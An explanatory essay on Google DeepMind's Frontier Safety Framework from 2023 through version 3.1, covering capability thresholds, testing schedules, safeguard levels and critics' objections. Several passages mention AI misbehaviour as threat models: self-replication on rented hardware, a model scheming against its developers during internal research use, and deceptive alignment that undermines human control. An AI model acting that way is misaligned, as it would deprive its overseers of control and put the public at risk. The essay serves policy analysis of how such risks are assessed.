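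In March 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They tested Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (whether a model can spread copies of itself) and self-reasoning (whether it can reason about and modify itself). They found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged some early warning signs.

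Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the FSF builds on this research. The research paper also explored ways to measure how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, and collected predictions from expert forecasters. Such measures matter because a pass-or-fail result gives no warning before a model succeeds. Two models may both fail at a ten-step attack, but one that fails at the ninth step is much closer to being dangerous than one that fails at the second.

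Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cites the UK government's paper on emerging safety processes and work by METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. It also thanks METR for its expertise on responsible capability scaling. It does not cite the company's own response to the government, so readers have to judge the link between the two documents from their contents.

The FSF came out on a Friday. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that the company would discuss it the following week at the AI summit in Seoul, the successor to the Bletchley summit. Lue (2024) presented the FSF in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* as a contribution to shared frameworks for managing risk. At the summit, Google and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise to publish frameworks of this kind. In *DeepMind's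 "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch guessed from the timing alone that the company had rushed the document out for Seoul.

### How the first version worked

The FSF is based on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), levels of ability at which a model may pose heightened risk unless safeguards are in place. To set a CCL, staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm in a given field, then determine the minimum capabilities it would need to cause that harm. The first version has seven CCLs in four fields.

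The autonomy CCL describes a model that can acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. One biosecurity CCL describes a model that can significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and another describes a model that can help an expert develop a new one. The cybersecurity CCLs describe a model that can fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and one that lets an amateur carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure.

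The remaining two CCLs concern machine-learning research. At the lower level, a model could significantly accelerate AI research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. At the higher level, it could automate the whole research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. The company worried that anyone who misused such a model could quickly build other dangerous ones. No CCL contains a number apart from this tripling, so reviewers could disagree about whether a model had reached a given CCL.

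Google DeepMind aimed to test its models every time their effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main training. Effective compute combines a model's size, its training data, the computing power used and any improvement in algorithms in a single measure of performance. For example, tripling the computing power and using an algorithm that is twice as efficient multiplies effective compute by six. The company estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

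These tests are called early warning evaluations, and passing one is a sign that a model may be approaching a CCL. The company would set the pass mark low enough that a model should pass before it comes within one testing interval of a CCL. A model that fails should therefore still need more than six times as much effective compute to reach one, which leaves time for another test.

The reasoning holds only if abilities grow fairly smoothly, and Hassabis had just said that they sometimes don't. Zvi Mowshowitz raised this objection in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, and noted that Anthropic tested each time effective compute increased fourfold and OpenAI each time it doubled. For a model with 64 times the effective compute of its predecessor, OpenAI's interval would require six tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

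When a model passes the evaluations, staff write a response plan that draws on two scales of safeguards. Security levels run from 0, ordinary industry practice such as multi-factor authentication, to 4, where people generally cannot access the model weights. Deployment levels run from 0, standard safety training and filters, to 3, high confidence that nobody can reach the dangerous capability. At deployment level 2, the company would release a model only after showing that its safeguards met a robustness target and having a red team check them. Google DeepMind said that how to reach deployment level 3 technically was an open research problem.

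A model might also pass an evaluation threshold before the safeguards are ready. In that case the company would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The 2023 policy specified no such action. Mowshowitz summarised the clause as a promise to halt, which is too generous, because the second option lets work continue while staff test more carefully. The clause's purpose is firmer than its wording, since no model should reach a CCL without appropriate security, and the company should not deploy one that has reached a CCL without appropriate safeguards. The company left the definition of "appropriate" for later.

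### What changed from the 2023 plan

| Point | October 2023 policy | FSF 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When extra safeguards begin | Before or during training, according to a forecast | After a model passes an early warning evaluation |
| Thresholds | Risk categories with no stated boundaries | Seven CCLs, described in words |
| Fields of concern | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, autonomous replication | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, autonomy, machine-learning research |
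| Testing schedule | Monitoring during training, at no stated interval | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning |
| If safeguards are not ready | No stated action | A hold, or additional protocols |
| Who reviews | The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), and an expert committee for relaxing safeguards | No named body |
| Telling outsiders | Possible disclosure to "appropriate stakeholders" | Still "exploring" when to alert them |

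Persuasion was a testing priority in 2023, but the first Frontier Safety Framework has no Critical Capability Level for it. Mowshowitz found this strange, since the company had already tested Gemini 1.5 for persuasion. A reader replied that persuasion was much less likely than the other fields to enable extreme harm in the next few years. The company gave only a general explanation, that its initial research pointed to the four chosen fields as the most likely sources of severe risk. Adding machine-learning research was an improvement, because a model that speeds up AI development can make every other danger arrive sooner.

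The absence of a review body is harder to understand. The company presented the FSF as a complement to its existing practices, so the RSC may well have kept its role. But the FSF itself did not specify who would decide that a model had passed a test, approve the response plan or order a hold.

The most important change is when safeguards begin. For example, a hypothetical model called Heron solved 52% of the hacking tasks, and under the 2023 plan it had strict security from the first day of training.

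Under the FSF, the company would start from the CCL and work backwards to the pass mark. Suppose staff think that a model able to help an amateur attack national infrastructure would solve about 67% of the tasks. In the example, ten times the computing power adds 15 points, so six times adds about 12 (15 × log₁₀ 6 ≈ 11.7), assuming that algorithms stay the same. The pass mark can therefore be no higher than 55%. Heron, at 52%, never reaches it, so the company writes no response plan and trains and releases Heron with ordinary safeguards. This saves the company a lot of work if Heron is as harmless as it looks, but if the tests understate its abilities, the weaker safeguards will have made a more capable model easier to steal throughout.

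Suppose that Heron scores 70% halfway through training. The 2023 plan had no rule for this case. Heron will use ten times the computing power of its predecessor, so the next FSF test falls 60% of the way through. Heron passes it, so staff have to write a response plan and either pause the work or add protocols. But Heron had already scored above the 67% that staff associated with the CCL, so it may have become dangerous while its weights had only ordinary protection. A company that used forecasts to set safeguards before training and also tested on a fixed schedule would have handled both cases better. Google DeepMind published the forecasting approach in its 2023 plan and the testing schedule in the FSF seven months later.

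### Aims and commitments

Stein-Perlman thought the choice of fields was good and the details on testing reasonable. His main complaint was that the FSF contained no commitments. It often used the word "aim" but never "commit", and even the testing schedule was an aim. He also thought it was too imprecise for anyone to commit to, because it listed levels of safeguards and capability without matching one to the other. For example, a "level 1" CCL did not call for level 1 security. Mowshowitz agreed that the FSF was weak and unambitious, though he thought any framework was far better than none and gave the company credit for applying it to all of Google.

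It is also hard to judge whether the CCLs were too high, because the FSF did not specify whether strong safeguards would begin well below them. Both critics thought the CCLs described very dangerous models, and a high threshold is alarming unless strong safeguards begin well before it.

Rohin Shah, who helped write the FSF, replied in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post that the company preferred to try the framework and fix its problems before committing to it, because the science was at an early stage. He also clarified that "deployment" meant release outside the company. Stein-Perlman was more worried about a model that schemes against its developers while they use it internally for AI research. Shah agreed that the deployment safeguards did not address this, and said the team had started with deliberate misuse because it seemed likely to appear first.

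Later that year, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), from the safety team, acknowledged in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that critics had "accurately" observed the lack of commitments, but argued that what mattered was whether the work got done. The company had run and reported dangerous capability evaluations for Gemini 1.5, which they considered sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. They named matching CCLs to safeguards as a priority, and said that such a policy is harder to carry out at Google, which has many separate products built on frontier models, than at a company with one chatbot.

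The reply is convincing about testing, because the company was doing the testing it had declined to promise. It is less convincing about what should follow a worrying result. Holding back a finished product costs a company far more than testing it, and in 2024 Google DeepMind had no record of holding products back under the FSF that could stand in for a commitment.

### The later versions

Google DeepMind had aimed to implement the FSF by early 2025, and by its own account it did. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 4 February, reported that the company had built the FSF into its process for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. Version 2.0, issued the same day, recommended a security level for each CCL, which closed part of the gap that critics had stressed. For models that reached a misuse CCL, it also required a safety case, a reasoned argument that safeguards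 have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, which a "corporate governance body" had to approve before general release. The company also began to address deceptive alignment, the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control.

Outsiders still questioned whether Google kept its word. In August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published *Dear Sir Demis 2025*, an appeal backed by 63 British parliamentarians. One of them, the Bishop of Oxford, accused Google of failing to honour its safety commitments. Another, Baroness Kidron, said that voluntary promises work only if the public knows when testing happened and who did it.

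Version 3.0 followed on 22 September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a CCL for harmful manipulation, a subject that had been missing since 2023. It also extended safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that reach the machine-learning research CCLs, which partly addresses Stein-Perlman's worry.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) drops the sixfold testing interval and the clause on pausing work. The company would instead assess a new frontier model for its first external release, and again if a later version became materially more capable. Staff could also accept weaker safeguards if another company's public model was equally capable and poorly protected, since a further release would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful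 one determines how strong everyone's safeguards are.

In version 3.1 (17 April 2026), the company added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the CCLs and cover significant but not severe harm. It also raised the recommended security for the misuse CCLs to guard against insiders and well-resourced criminals. In *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, Rijo (2026) counted five CCLs and two tracked levels, and found that 3.1 was still the newest version in late September.

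Safeguards are still only loosely matched to capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the recommended level of security for a model's weights unless the company "otherwise" judges its protection adequate. Version 3.1 also adds a section on governance. A member of the research institute GovAI found this section thin in a review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The section does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree, which the 2023 policy had also left open.

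Google has since shown some restraint in practice. On 30 September 2026 it temporarily withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, covers assessments against CCLs and tracked levels, as well as independent testing by outside parties. Restricting a release is the kind of costly decision missing from the record in 2024, whether or not the FSF prompted it.

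The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, before that decision, gave Google DeepMind a C overall (2.01 out of 4.3). The company ranked third of nine, behind Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28). Its safety framework also got a C, while Anthropic's got a B- and OpenAI's a C+. The institute credited the company with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment to the FSF, but urged it to make its thresholds measurable and to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing. The institute also found it unclear which body in the company, if any, could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement.
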